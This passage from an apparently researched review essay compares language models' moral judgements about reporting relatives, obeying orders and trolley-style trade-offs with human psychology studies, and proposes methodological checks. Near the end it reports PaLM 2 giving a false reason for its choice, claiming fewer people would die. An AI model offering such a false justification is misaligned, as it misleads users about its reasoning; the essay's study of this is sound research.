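Powdthavee's explanation is that the model has to fill in details the ambiguous stories leave out. Whether a bribe is excusable depends partly on whether a court would protect an innocent driver. Danish and Bengali writers have had different experiences of officials, so text in their languages may lead a model to different assumptions. Judging someone who hides a friend's mistake requires no such assumption. When a story states that the institution has failed, the model has less to guess, and Powdthavee suspects that post-training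 also pushes models towards one standard answer.

Some of the results fit this explanation. In the stories about extortion by officials, Danish and Japanese ratings were stricter than Hindi and Bengali ones. Across all nine languages, however, differences in ratings did not reliably track differences in the quality of government. They did so only when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a choice made after seeing the results. The models were also asked to rate "the decision described" in the ambiguous stories, while the question named the decision in the other two groups. The vaguer wording may have produced some of the extra spread.

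The story most relevant to family loyalty is about a manager who hires a relative over a better candidate. Its ambiguous version had a spread of 0.040, the lowest of the 15 ambiguous stories. The explicit version, which adds that family loyalty is important in the manager's social context and that the relative needs the job, had a spread of 0.158. These added facts may carry different weight in different languages, but the explicit stories also included culturally adapted translations, which varied more than direct ones.

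All these differences are small. The largest spread for any of the institutional stories was 0.342 on the five-point scale, and in an earlier study by Powdthavee, language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. The published results combine the loyalty stories with the other controls and show no sign that language reverses models' views on loyalty. The loyalty stories involve friends, so they do not test duties to parents or siblings.

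*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences. A later version of the paper covers 13 open models and six languages. One of its datasets contains dilemmas judged by native speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasons varied less than the verdicts. The model examined most closely appealed mainly to results in every language except Hindi, where it appealed most often to duty.

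They also tested whether words associated with loyalty predicted the models' verdicts on translated dilemmas. Such words made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in Hindi but less likely in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. If this reflected how models treat loyalty, the direction of loyalty's effect on their verdicts would depend on the language.

The evidence for that is weak. A dilemma can contain loyalty words without involving a choice about loyalty, and the researchers had translated the word list from English. On the dilemmas with native judgments, the annotators' scores for loyalty did not reliably predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. The low agreement in Hindi might also come from errors unrelated to loyalty, if the models understand Hindi less well.

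### Noise and wording effects

The sceptic's evidence contains both random noise, which makes a model's lean towards one kind of duty harder to detect, and wording effects, which push answers in one direction and can create or hide a lean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would favour reporting 90% of strangers and 70% of relatives, but a confusing format makes 40% of its answers random, with both options equally likely. The rate for strangers becomes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74, and the rate for relatives becomes 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, but the model still favours reporting strangers more often. Noise of this kind would make researchers underestimate how much family matters to a model, but if they collect enough answers, it cannot explain why they find a difference.

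In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), the wording of the prompt affected how often 12 models chose one of two alternatives, such as a compromise, over either side of a dilemma. The original prompt asked them to consider ethics, feasibility and how well each option resolved the conflict. All 12 chose the alternatives less often with a neutral prompt than with the original, and more often with a prompt about resolving conflict than with the neutral one. Asking more questions with the original prompt would only have measured that prompt's effect more precisely.

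Wording effects threaten claims about how often a model favours reporting more than claims about how much a family tie changes that rate. Suppose one wording gives reporting rates of 0.90 for strangers and 0.80 for relatives, and another gives 0.60 and 0.50. The family tie lowers the rate by 0.10 under both wordings, but the model nearly always favours reporting only under the first. The high reporting ratios in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* are therefore more exposed to the sceptic's argument than Sauter and Schirmer's shifts are. A wording could still distort a shift if it affected one version of a story more than the other. "Setting personal feelings aside", for instance, would matter little in a story about a stranger and a great deal in one about a brother.

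The best evidence against this view is that some preferences remain after averaging across versions of a question. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three question forms and both answer orders. Most of their models still followed the rule, and the averages for all 22 moved towards breaking it when someone close would benefit. Models with no consistent response to closeness would probably not all have moved the same way. The preference for truth over loyalty that Yuan and colleagues found also held among the answers that stayed the same in all four versions of the question.

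It is also unreasonable to demand that wording make no difference. As Wasson and colleagues point out, people's moral judgments too shift with the order and wording of questions, and few would conclude that people have no moral views.

But averaging removes only the effects of what the researchers varied. All three of Sauter and Schirmer's question forms make the model choose between the same two acts. The extra wordings in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* all ask for a yes or no with a short reason. Neither experiment shows that the same lean would appear in open advice, where the Reddit results changed most. The sceptic is therefore right that nobody can yet infer a chatbot's advice to the bookkeeper from its forced choices, but would be wrong to call those choices arbitrary.

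### The minimum checks

Before claiming that a model systematically prefers one kind of duty, a researcher should do at least the following:

1. Repeat identical prompts and change an irrelevant detail, to learn how much the answers vary for no moral reason.
2. Balance the order and labels of the options. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes one method, which assigns a random letter to each verdict. In yes-or-no questions, "yes" should mean reporting in half the prompts and staying silent in the other half, because of the biases that Huang measured.
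3. Include some cases with an obvious answer, to confirm that the model understands the format.
4. Use several wordings, including some from the other side of the conflict, and publish the result for each one as well as the average.
5. Ask for open advice as well as a forced choice, and have people check how a program classifies the replies.
6. Keep the question identical across the conditions being compared, and have native speakers check any translations.

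The lean should point the same way in most wordings and in both formats, and it should be clearly larger than the variation from the first check. If it appears in only one format or language, the researcher should report it as a finding about that format or language only. None of the experiments on family described so far passes all six checks. Sauter and Schirmer come closest on wording and order, but they did not test open advice. Jeripity Venkata's audit tested open advice but used only one wording of each dilemma.

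## Which human answers models should be compared with

If a model recommends that the bookkeeper report her father in every wording and format, whether it is stricter than people depends on which question those people answered: what they would do in her place, what she ought to do, or what they think of a daughter who reports her father.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 in 100 people say they would report their own father for a serious fraud, 75 in 100 think a daughter should, and a model recommends reporting 80 times in 100. The model is 40 points stricter than what people say they would do, but only 5 points stricter than what they think is right. The other 35 points are the should-would gap, the difference between what people think is right and what they expect people, themselves included, to do. A researcher who compared the model's recommendations with what people say they would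 do would mistake that gap for a difference between people and the model.

Kim and colleagues asked models what is right, what people do and what the model itself would do, but they had no proper sample of people to compare the models with. Psychologists have asked people similar questions, but mostly about different crimes and on different scales.

### What people would do about a friend or brother

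In 2020, Weidman, Sowden, Berg and Kross published ten experiments, with 2,847 participants, on how people respond when a stranger or someone close to them does wrong. In the typical scenario, which Sowden describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, you see someone steal a smartphone from a shop, and a police officer asks whether you know anything about it. The thief is either a stranger or your best friend. Participants said they would protect people close to them more than strangers, and the difference was larger for more serious offences. According to the British Psychological Society, they also protected people close to them who had committed sexual harassment, which ranged from whistling to groping.

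The finding is well replicated among Americans. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, count more than 25 such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, all in the United States. They put the effect for severe offences at 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Some of these experiments come from the same few researchers, but Lee and Holyoak found the same thing independently.

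The three experiments in Lee and Holyoak's *But he’s my brother* are the most useful here because they concern a relative and separate the facts of the crime from the decision to report it. Participants rated their willingness to report on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly).

| Experiment | Facts of the offence | Would report a stranger | Would report a brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambiguous | 4.41 | 2.57 |
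| 2 | Clear | 4.93 | 3.44 |
| 3 | Ambiguous for half the participants | 4.78 | 3.42 |

Even with clear facts, the average for a brother is almost exactly at the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, the average drops by 1.49 points from stranger to brother and by 1.44 from felony to misdemeanour. Replacing a stranger with a brother therefore mattered about as much as changing a stabbing to a punch, or a hit-and-run to drunk driving.

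Weidman and colleagues found that the gap between brother and stranger grew with the severity of the crime. Lee and Holyoak did not find this, but they did not find that the gap closed either. Neither result supports the expectation that family loyalty gives way once the crime is bad enough. Models may differ from people here, since the models in the whistleblower experiment used a smaller share of loyalty words when the crime was worse.

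These answers also reflect self-interest, however. Sowden reports that participants thought lying to the officer was in their own interest as well as the offender's. *Culture of Silence*, a study of culture and eyewitness reports, draws on a model in which witnesses weigh what they would gain and lose by cooperating with the police. A person who reports a brother may lose him and fall out with the rest of the family. A language model loses nothing by reporting, so it could be more willing to report than people are, even if it shared all their moral beliefs.

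Grammatical person may also explain some of the difference. Weidman and colleagues found that participants were more likely to tell the truth about a friend's serious offence if they first thought about the situation in the third person, using their own names instead of "I". The main template in the whistleblower experiment is about "someone" who witnesses a crime, whereas Lee and Holyoak asked about "your brother". People given the models' exact prompts might have favoured reporting more than Lee and Holyoak's participants did.

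The situations in these experiments were imagined, and people may misjudge what they would do if they faced a real officer. In many of the scenarios, protecting the offender also meant lying to the police, but the bookkeeper can protect her father by saying nothing. People might shield relatives more often when silence is enough.

### What people think they should do

Soter and colleagues (2021), in *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love*, ask whether people think it morally right to treat close others differently. People might think it wrong because universalist principles require equal treatment, or right because close relationships create special obligations, such as protecting a friend. As the title indicates, people would do things for those they love that they think they shouldn't.

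The models in the whistleblower experiment showed a gap in the same direction, so in that respect they resemble people.

A gap between what people think one should do and what they would do doesn't show that their moral judgments are impartial. Suppose 95 in 100 people think one should report a stranger, 75 think one should report a brother, and 40 would report him. The should-would gap for a brother is 35 points, but people's "should" answers still favour him over a stranger by 20 points. A model that gave 95 for both would be more impartial than people think one should be. The comparison with models depends on the size of that 20-point difference, which can't be inferred from the existence of a should-would gap.

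Lee and Holyoak's second experiment gives some indirect evidence. When the facts were clear, its 327 participants judged an offence just as unethical when a brother had committed it as when a stranger had. This held even for participants who had first decided whether to report the brother, and so had a motive to play the offence down. Participants who found the act more unethical were more willing to report it, but the correlation was 0.56 for strangers and only 0.18 for brothers. People seem to know that the brother did wrong, but decide whether to report him mostly on other grounds.

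But the question was about the brother's act, and a person can consider that act extremely unethical and still believe that a sibling shouldn't report it to the police. So equal ratings of the offence don't show that people think they should be as willing to report a brother as to report a stranger.

People sometimes judge those close to them more leniently than strangers or acquaintances. Forbes and Stellar's *When the Ones We Love Misbehave* (2022) reports this result from four studies, in which participants considered imagined wrongs, wrongs they remembered, wrongs they reported from daily life and new examples of bad behaviour. Lee and Holyoak found leniency only when the facts were unclear. The findings may differ because remembered quarrels and daily transgressions usually leave more room for excuses than a stabbing on the street, but this is only a guess.

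The University at Albany's *Psychology research finds we don’t empathize with others equally* describes research suggesting a similar conflict between feeling and principle. People felt more empathy for some than for others but thought it morally better to feel it equally. Someone can hold that view and still think she owes her sister more help than she owes a stranger, so the finding doesn't show that people want to act impartially.

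### How observers judge those who favour family

People judging somebody else's choice have no relative of their own at stake, so their answers show more clearly whether they value partiality or merely give in to it.

*What We Owe to Family* by McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) includes a story about John, who notices two people moving into flats down the hall. One is a stranger, and the other is a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. He has time to help only one of them move her furniture. In the first experiment, 209 Americans read stories like this and rated how good a person the helper was, from 1 to 7. Helpers who chose the relative averaged 5.35, and those who chose the stranger averaged 4.91.

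When only one person needed help, participants instead rated helping a stranger higher (6.27) than helping a relative (6.07). They evidently admired kindness to strangers, and rated John lower only when he chose a stranger over his cousin. This fits the idea that people have obligations to kin. Helping a cousin is partly a duty, so it earns less credit, but choosing a stranger over her breaks that duty. In a later experiment, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the helper had fulfilled an obligation, and choosing the relative scored 6.27, compared with 5.20 for choosing the stranger.

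The preference is modest. Even the helper who passed over a relative scored 4.91, above the neutral point of 4, so participants on average rated him a good person. The averages don't show how many participants preferred the helper who chose a relative and how many saw no difference.

The preference reversed when the helper's position called for fairness. Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to discuss graduate school on their only day off, and one is her cousin's daughter. Participants thought better of professors like Debbie who met the student they didn't know than of those who met their relative. Observers therefore have no fixed ranking of family and strangers. A model would differ from their judgments if it gave family the same extra weight in every situation, or no extra weight at all.

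Hughes's *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) extends the result to life-or-death cases. In three of four studies, participants rated someone who acted impartially as less moral than someone who favoured a person close to them, largely because they inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy and compassion. The exception was the fourth study, in which participants accepted a breach of a relationship's obligations if there was a strong enough alternative justification. Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021), in *Biased benevolence*, likewise found that participants objected to helping distant people when the same resources could have gone to someone closer, even though the distant people gained more.

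Observers who infer that impartial people lack empathy seem to be wrong about many of them. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a paper on the psychology of utilitarian thinking, reports that impartial concern for others' welfare is closely associated with empathic concern. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* (2025) found that people committed to impartial beneficence care much more than average about distant others and keep a high level of concern for those close to them. Observers may misjudge an impartial person's character, but that doesn't settle whether they are right about what he owed his family. Either way, the fact that they object is what matters for a comparison with models.

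This may not carry over to the bookkeeper. John's cousin has done nothing wrong, while the bookkeeper's father has stolen $20,000, and stopping a serious fraud might well count as the kind of strong justification Hughes describes. Observers could therefore prefer the man who helps his cousin and also approve of the daughter who reports her father. The physician in Wu and Dreher's experiment earned approval for reporting fraud, but he had no relative to protect. We lack observers' ratings comparing someone who reports a parent or a brother with someone who keeps quiet.

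### Japanese and American answers

For reporting crimes, the best direct comparison suggests that Western answers depend more on relationships and Eastern answers are more impartial, the opposite of what writers on AI often assume.

Baldwin and colleagues asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people to name a real person in their lives, either close or distant, and imagine seeing that person commit a minor or a serious crime. In the imagined scene, a police officer then asks what they saw. Participants answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers reversed so that a higher score means more protection of the offender.

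| Country | Distant person | Close person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.45 | 4.51 | 1.06 |
| Japan | 3.15 | 3.56 | 0.41 |

Participants in both countries protected offenders more when they were close to them, but closeness had more than twice as large an effect among Americans. The two countries hardly differed in how much participants protected distant offenders. The pattern was the same for minor and serious crimes.

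The two groups also meant different things by loyalty. Americans tended to think it loyal to keep quiet, especially about someone close. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to call it loyal to tell the officer, whoever the offender was. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants see loyalty as owed to society at large. If so, a model that recommends reporting may score low on "loyalty" because the researcher built an American idea of loyalty into the measure.

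The Japanese participants still worried more about harm to a close offender than to a distant one. They also found decisions about close others harder than Americans did, and were less satisfied with them afterwards. In a second study, 338 people wrote freely about what they would do when a police officer was nearby but hadn't noticed the crime. Americans more often said they would support the offender, for instance by warning them or helping them escape. Japanese participants had nearly eight times the odds of saying they would try to persuade the offender to put things right, for example by surrendering to the police. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they said they would report the person themselves, so a forced choice about reporting would have missed most of the difference between them.

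To test whether concern for society was the cause, the researchers asked 941 Americans to imagine living in a human colony on a planet called Zorp. Some learned that colonists decide based on what is best for themselves and their friends, and others that colonists decide based on what is best for the whole colony. The second rule made participants 0.36 points less protective of offenders, with about the same effect for close and distant ones. Concern for society therefore better explains why people are generally willing to report offenders than why closeness matters less in Japan.

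A fourth study varied who the victim was. When someone close to the participants had wronged somebody else, Japanese participants were again less protective of the wrongdoer than Americans were, but by only 0.40 points. The difference disappeared when the participants themselves were the victims, because Japanese participants became more protective. This fits the explanation, since a private wrong has fewer consequences for society.

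An older finding seems to point the other way. Baldwin and colleagues cite Miller and Bersoff (1992), who compared India with the United States, for the expectation that people in collectivist cultures put responsibilities to one another before justice. Both results can be right, because India and Japan are different cultures, and people in a culture may be expected to do a lot to help a relative in need but little to protect a relative who harms outsiders. "Collectivist" covers both devotion to particular people and devotion to society as a whole, and these conflict in the whistleblower's dilemma.

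So a model that tells an American to report her best friend is not simply repeating what Americans would do. It might still reflect what they call right, or what American laws and workplace codes require, and we can't tell which from these experiments. The experiments don't support the opposite generalization either. Baldwin and colleagues used convenience samples from two countries, did not preregister their analyses, and let participants name friends as well as relatives. Their results also have no bearing on autonomy.

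### Punishing a relative without the police

People who refuse to report a relative often intend to do something else about the offence. Participants in Weidman and colleagues' study justified lying to a police officer by saying they would punish the offender themselves.

*The Relational Nature of Punishment*, published in January 2026, reports five preregistered experiments in which 2,170 participants considered a wrong someone had done to a third person. When the offender was close to them, participants wanted the authorities to punish the offender less, but they punished the offender more themselves and were more likely to confront them. The effects grew with closeness and held for offences of differing seriousness. Participants felt self-blame as well as blame for the offender.

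Forbes and Stellar found that people have less desire to punish or criticise those close to them, which appears to conflict with this. The most likely reason is that "punishment" covers very different things. A mother may want her son to escape a penalty but still be the first to shout at him and make him apologise. Only the newer experiments clearly separate what people want the authorities to do from what they would do themselves.

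This changes how a "no" to reporting should be interpreted when comparing people with models. If the bookkeeper confronts her father, makes him repay the $20,000 and threatens to go to the company if he does it again, she has taken the fraud seriously. A yes-or-no experiment would still group her with a daughter who helps him forge the next slip. A chatbot that advises her to confront him first is probably closer to ordinary human practice than its reporting ratio suggests, though private punishment may be worth very little to the company's other employees.

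### Which findings about models hold up

Models probably favour reporting relatives more than people do. In the whistleblower experiment, the models' own decisions averaged above 0.9 in favour of reporting, although that figure includes decisions about strangers. People's willingness to report a brother is near the middle of the scale, at 3.44 out of 6. The size of the difference is unknown because a rating is not a percentage and the crimes differ. The models' predictions about people seem much closer to people's actual answers.

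The claim that models are more impartial than people's *moral judgments* is unproven. Testing it requires knowing how much a family tie lowers people's "should" answers in the same scenes, and four annotators are too few to measure that.

Sauter and Schirmer's finding that models bend less than people also depends on one kind of human answer. Their participants answered on gut feeling, so their answers are probably closer to what they would do than to what they would, on reflection, say they should do. The models were given a similar choice, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

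Kirgis compared how wrong models and people rated the same acts, so the gap between what people say they should do and what they say they would do can't explain why models rated disloyalty as less wrong than people did. The finding still holds, but few of the scenes resemble informing on a relative.

None of these experiments provides a baseline for advice about marriage or a career. The survey answers Jeripity Venkata meant to use would be closer to what people say they should do than to what they would do, and Borah and colleagues' survey suggests that the two can differ in these decisions as well.

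People's answers about what they would do seem to me the wrong standard for judging a chatbot's advice, since a user who asks "What should I do?" is not asking what most people would bring themselves to do.

 The natural human counterpart is the advice that people give, and an adviser doesn't have to face the family afterwards.

### The study that is missing

A matched study would give people and models the same scenes and questions. Each scene would state the relationship, as in "your brother has padded his travel expenses by $20,000, and you keep the books". Each participant would answer only one of four questions: whether reporting is right, whether they would report, whether most people would, or what they would advise a friend to do. That way, nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. Another group would rate a person who reported and a person who kept quiet.

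For each question, the quantity to compare is the drop in reporting caused by the relationship:

drop = P(favours reporting | stranger) − P(favours reporting | relative)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people call reporting right in 95% of cases for strangers and 80% for relatives, a drop of 15 percentage points. They would actually report 85% of strangers and 45% of relatives, a drop of 40 points. A model calls reporting right in 97% of cases for strangers and 92% for relatives, a drop of 5 points. In judging what is right, the model gives the family tie less weight than people do, by 10 points. Comparing the model's judgments with what people would do, instead of with what they call right, would make that difference look like 35 points.

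With 300 people for each version of a scene, the typical error in a drop would be about 0.04 at most. If the researchers pooled several scenes, they could detect a difference of 0.10 in most cases. Friends and relatives need separate versions, because an average over "close others" can hide an obligation to kin. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking*, a paper on people who take the blame for others, reviews evidence that people favour kin over non-kin even when they feel equally close to both emotionally.

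The researchers should recruit in at least the United States, Japan and India, and include scenes about helping an innocent relative as well as shielding a guilty one. That would test whether the Japanese and Indian findings differ because of the country or the kind of loyalty. The models and some participants should also answer in their own words, and local readers should record whether each reply recommends reporting the offender, confronting them, arranging repayment or doing nothing.

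## Whether duties of a job or rank are treated like duties to family

The bookkeeper is an employee as well as a daughter. She owes her company things she does not owe other companies, such as accurate books and some discretion. If models give little weight to every duty that comes from a particular position or relationship, they should discount her duties to the company as much as her duties to her father. They should also discount a soldier's duty to obey and a patient's reasons for deferring to a doctor. If they discount only what she owes her father, a general preference for impartial rules cannot be the whole explanation.

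Her case is a poor test because her job and the impartial duty both favour reporting the fraud. A better test is a case where the two conflict, such as when following an order would leave strangers in danger.

### Advice about managers and doctors

In one dilemma from Jeripity Venkata's advice audit, an employee is certain that a manager's decision will harm a project and waste resources. People in that workplace think it disrespectful to object openly to a senior, objecting could damage the employee's career, and colleagues recommend silence. The models' advice was 0.26 points more deferential than the audit's survey anchor, the only clear result in that direction among the ten dilemmas. In the dilemma about an arranged marriage, the advice was 1.78 points more individualist than the anchor.

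The figure of −0.26 means little by itself. The anchor comes from a survey question about confidence in the government, and it ranges from 1.00 for China to 5.00 for Mexico. A reply scoring 3.1 would therefore count as strongly individualist in China and strongly deferential in Mexico. But the contrast with marriage does not depend on the anchors. Adding the average anchor of 3.37 back to the gap gives an advice score of about 3.1 for the manager dilemma, which is close to the midpoint of 3, and about 4.2 for the arranged marriage.

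Models were less deferential towards doctors than towards managers. In the doctor dilemma, a patient who has read extensively about an illness doubts the prescribed treatment. The doctor has dismissed the patient's concerns, and the family says that questioning doctors is inappropriate. The audit's text gives no separate figure for this case, but it is one of the eight with an individualist lean. It has the same anchor as the manager dilemma, so the anchor cancels out when the two are compared, and the advice to the patient must have scored more than 0.26 points higher than the advice to the employee. The same holds for the student who wants to leave the degree their parents chose, so the student and employee cases give the audit's cleanest comparison between a parent's authority and a manager's.

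One possible reason is that the decisions belong to different people. The treatment affects the patient's own body and the degree affects the student's own life, while the project belongs to the company. An adviser who strongly valued autonomy could tell the patient to refuse the treatment and the employee to accept the manager's decision. The audit's dilemma about a religious event doesn't fit this explanation well, because the advice averaged only about 3.2 even though whether to attend is the user's own decision.

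A score near 3 also doesn't show that the models respected a duty to the manager. Jeripity Venkata reports that the models tended to recommend caution and deference, and suggests that they learned this from human-resources guides and management forums. But staying silent also protects the employee's career, and an employee arguably has a duty to the company to speak up about a costly mistake. A judge could also give a 3 to a compromise, such as raising the problem privately. The audit has no counts of replies recommending silence, a private conversation or an open objection.

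The caution probably doesn't extend to crimes at work. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, models favorably judged a physician who reported fraudulent billing. An employee who disagrees with a bad decision has a much weaker impartial duty to act than one who discovers a fraud.

### An order to stand down

Sauter and Schirmer found a sharper difference between people and models in scenes that include an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are at risk. A soldier's role requires obeying the order, but the impartial duty to protect people in danger favours disobeying it. In these scenes, all three kinds of added context changed people's answers a great deal but barely changed the models' answers.

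If this result is right, models do not discount every particular duty, because here they held to a duty of rank more firmly than people did. But the result comes from a qualitative reading of the 20 scenes in the human survey, and Sauter and Schirmer give no figures for the military scene. They generally call a shift large when it exceeds 0.2, but so few people saw each version that a shift of that size could partly be chance. They also measured all three human shifts against the same set of answers to the original scene. If the people who gave those answers happened to be unusually obedient, all three shifts would look too large.

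The models were not rigid about role obligations in general either. Under the rule "do your duty", stating good results shifted their answers by 0.079 on average, and describing suffering vividly shifted them by 0.085. Both effects were larger than that of closeness. Vivid suffering also moved the models more under this rule than under "do not kill" (0.047) or "do not break the law" (0.073). The command, rather than duty as such, seems to have kept the models' answers steady in the military scene.

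Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the cause is training that rewards models for following instructions. A model that has learned to do what users ask might treat any command in a text as binding. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the habit of obeying users extends to orders given to someone else, since the order in the story is for a soldier and the user only asks which act to choose. Models may instead have learned from military writing that soldiers must obey. Or they may have favoured obedience so strongly in the original scene that no added detail made a visible difference.

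Researchers could test the conjecture by replacing the order with a standing regulation that forbids the same rescue. If training to follow instructions is the cause, the order should reduce models' support for the rescue more than the regulation does, and the difference should be smaller in versions of the same models without that training.

### Employees in everyday dilemmas

An earlier dataset, *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), includes many more cases from working life. The paper tested six models on 1,360 dilemmas written by GPT-4, with 80 on each of 17 topics. In one, an employee at a pharmaceutical company discovers that the company is selling a drug while hiding its harmful side effects from the public. The employee must decide whether to risk a stable job to expose the truth, a choice between loyalty to the employer and the impartial duty to protect patients.

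GPT-4 also listed the values that each action would serve. For each value, Chiu and colleagues counted how often a model chose the action that served it and subtracted how often the model chose the other action. Overall, the models favoured care over loyalty. They also favoured self-expression (which includes personal autonomy and quality of life) over survival (economic and physical security).

Both results suggest that the models would tell the employee to expose the company, but the results for truthfulness are mixed. GPT-4-turbo favoured it by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B neglected it by 9.7% and Claude 3 Haiku also tended to neglect it. These models might therefore give different answers about the drug company.

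All the models also tended to neglect "safety", but this finding is hard to apply to the employee's dilemma because the category includes both health and employment. Exposing the company would protect the patients' health, while staying silent would protect the employee's job. The main results also combine all 17 topics, so a preference for care over loyalty could come mostly from dilemmas about friends and partners. These results therefore don't establish that models discount what employees owe their employers.

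One analysis comes closer to measuring obedience, using dilemmas that set independence and flexibility against obedience and authority. Claude 3 Haiku's choices scored 12.6 for the independence group of values and 15.3 for the obedience group. But 7.8 of the 15.3 points came from "dependence", which doesn't necessarily mean deference to a superior, and only 0.7 came from "authority".

The dataset also includes a dilemma that directly opposes duty to a job and duty to family. An employee who usually works overtime is due to work late on a critical project on the evening of a child's parent-teacher meeting. No crime has occurred and no stranger needs help, so an impartial rule gives little guidance. Chiu and colleagues didn't analyse such cases separately, but testing models on a few hundred of them would show whether they put employers before children. The test would need newer models, since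 all six in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

### A husband's theft

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of their five classic dilemmas is mainly about a duty of job or rank. The closest is the Heinz dilemma, which is about whether a husband should steal a drug that his wife will die without. Heinz cannot afford the drug, the druggist charges an extreme markup, and Heinz has exhausted the lawful ways to get it.

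All eight models called the theft justified when pressed to decide. According to Neuman and colleagues' summaries, the models mostly reasoned that life matters more than property and that the theft does less harm than a death. None of the summaries mentions what a husband owes his wife, so the models might have excused the same theft for a stranger, which Neuman and colleagues suggest testing. The result provides little evidence about role obligations, but it shows that these models will approve of breaking a law when the stakes are high enough. Gemini called the theft an emergency exception, not a general permission.

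The researchers also asked each model to rank the five moral foundations by importance. All eight put loyalty and authority in third and fourth place, and six put loyalty above authority. A general belief that rank matters more than group ties should have led them to put authority above loyalty. But these rankings are the models' descriptions of themselves, and a model could rank authority fourth in the abstract and still tell a soldier to obey.

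### Formal rules or cautious advice

There are two possible reasons why models support managers and commanders more firmly than parents. Models may give more weight to formal rules and institutions. Companies and armies have written rules and official ranks, while a mother's expectations about marriage usually have no official standing. Models could also be repeating the cautious advice of professionals. Human-resources guides warn against confronting a manager, while counsellors often encourage people to make their own decisions about marriage.

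Each explanation fits part of the evidence. The manager dilemma supports the cautious advice explanation, because no written rule requires the employee to be silent and the main danger is to the employee's career. The military order supports the respect for institutions explanation, because the order is official and the model must choose between two acts, so it cannot recommend asking for clarification. The doctor dilemma fits both, because medical rules generally let patients refuse treatment and a second opinion is standard advice. Some of Sauter and Schirmer's scenes count against respect for institutions, because a family tie moved models even though people held to a professional duty.

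A conflict between a professional duty and the law would help to separate them. None of these experiments includes one, so what follows is only a prediction. Suppose a reporter has promised a source anonymity. Her profession's code requires her to keep the promise, but a court orders her to name the source.

| Question | If models respect formal rules | If models repeat cautious advice |
|---|---|---|
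| Open advice | Obey the court, because its order is binding | Call a lawyer, tell the editor and challenge the order before deciding |
| Forced choice | Name the source | Choose whatever costs the reporter least |
| The court withdraws its order, but her employer will dismiss her unless she names the source | Support for naming the source falls sharply | Support for naming the source stays high |
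| The order stands, but the judge promises no penalty for refusing | Support for naming the source stays high | Support for naming the source falls sharply |

The prediction for formal rules assumes that models rank the law above a professional code, which is also a formal rule. If they ranked the code higher, they would tell the reporter to protect her source even under a binding order. The last two rows are the most informative because they separate the law from personal risk, which usually occur together.

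Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends naming the source in 80% of answers when the order is binding and the reporter would lose her job for refusing. If the figure falls to 35% when the order is withdrawn but stays at 78% when the penalty is removed, the model is responding to the law. The model is responding to the risk to her job if the figure instead stays at 77% without the order and falls to 40% without the penalty.

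The same design could include a family version, in which the reporter's source is her brother and she has promised him, as his sister, not to name him. If models protected the source because of the professional code but not because of the promise, that would be much better evidence than a comparison between a case about a manager and one about a marriage that they treat the two kinds of duty differently.

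## What trade-offs over lives show about family and impartiality

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Someone who judges acts only by their results and counts every life equally should divert it. Researchers have put many such problems to language models. A strong preference for saving more lives would not show that models put impartial rules before family, because nearly everyone in these problems is a stranger to the person deciding, so a model that always saves five strangers rather than one might still save a brother rather than five strangers.

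### A driverless car and two groups of strangers

The best-known version is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, and visitors choose which. According to *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024), the groups can differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and whether they are crossing lawfully. Scenes also vary in whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to hit them. The original experiment gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

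The standard version contains no relatives, so it tests whether people count lives equally and which social categories they favour, not kin obligation.

Researchers summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes, such as from young to elderly, and the others stay the same. For age, it is:

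AMCE = P(spare the group | young) − P(spare the group | elderly), averaged over the other factors

In an invented example, a model judges 100 scenes with a young group on one side and an elderly group on the other. In 50 scenes everyone is crossing on green, and the model spares the young in 45. In the other 50 the young are crossing on red, and the model spares them in 30. Subtracting the share of scenes in which it spares the elderly from the share in which it spares the young gives 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the first set and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the second. The AMCE is the average of the two, 0.50. A value of 1 would mean that the model always spares the young, and −1 that it always spares the elderly. This average doesn't show that the model favors the young much less when they are crossing illegally.

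### How models answered

The replications on language models started with *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), which turned the scenes into text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. PaLM 2, however, slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it why, it often answered falsely that fewer people would die, which shows that a model's stated reason can sound impartial when its choice is not.

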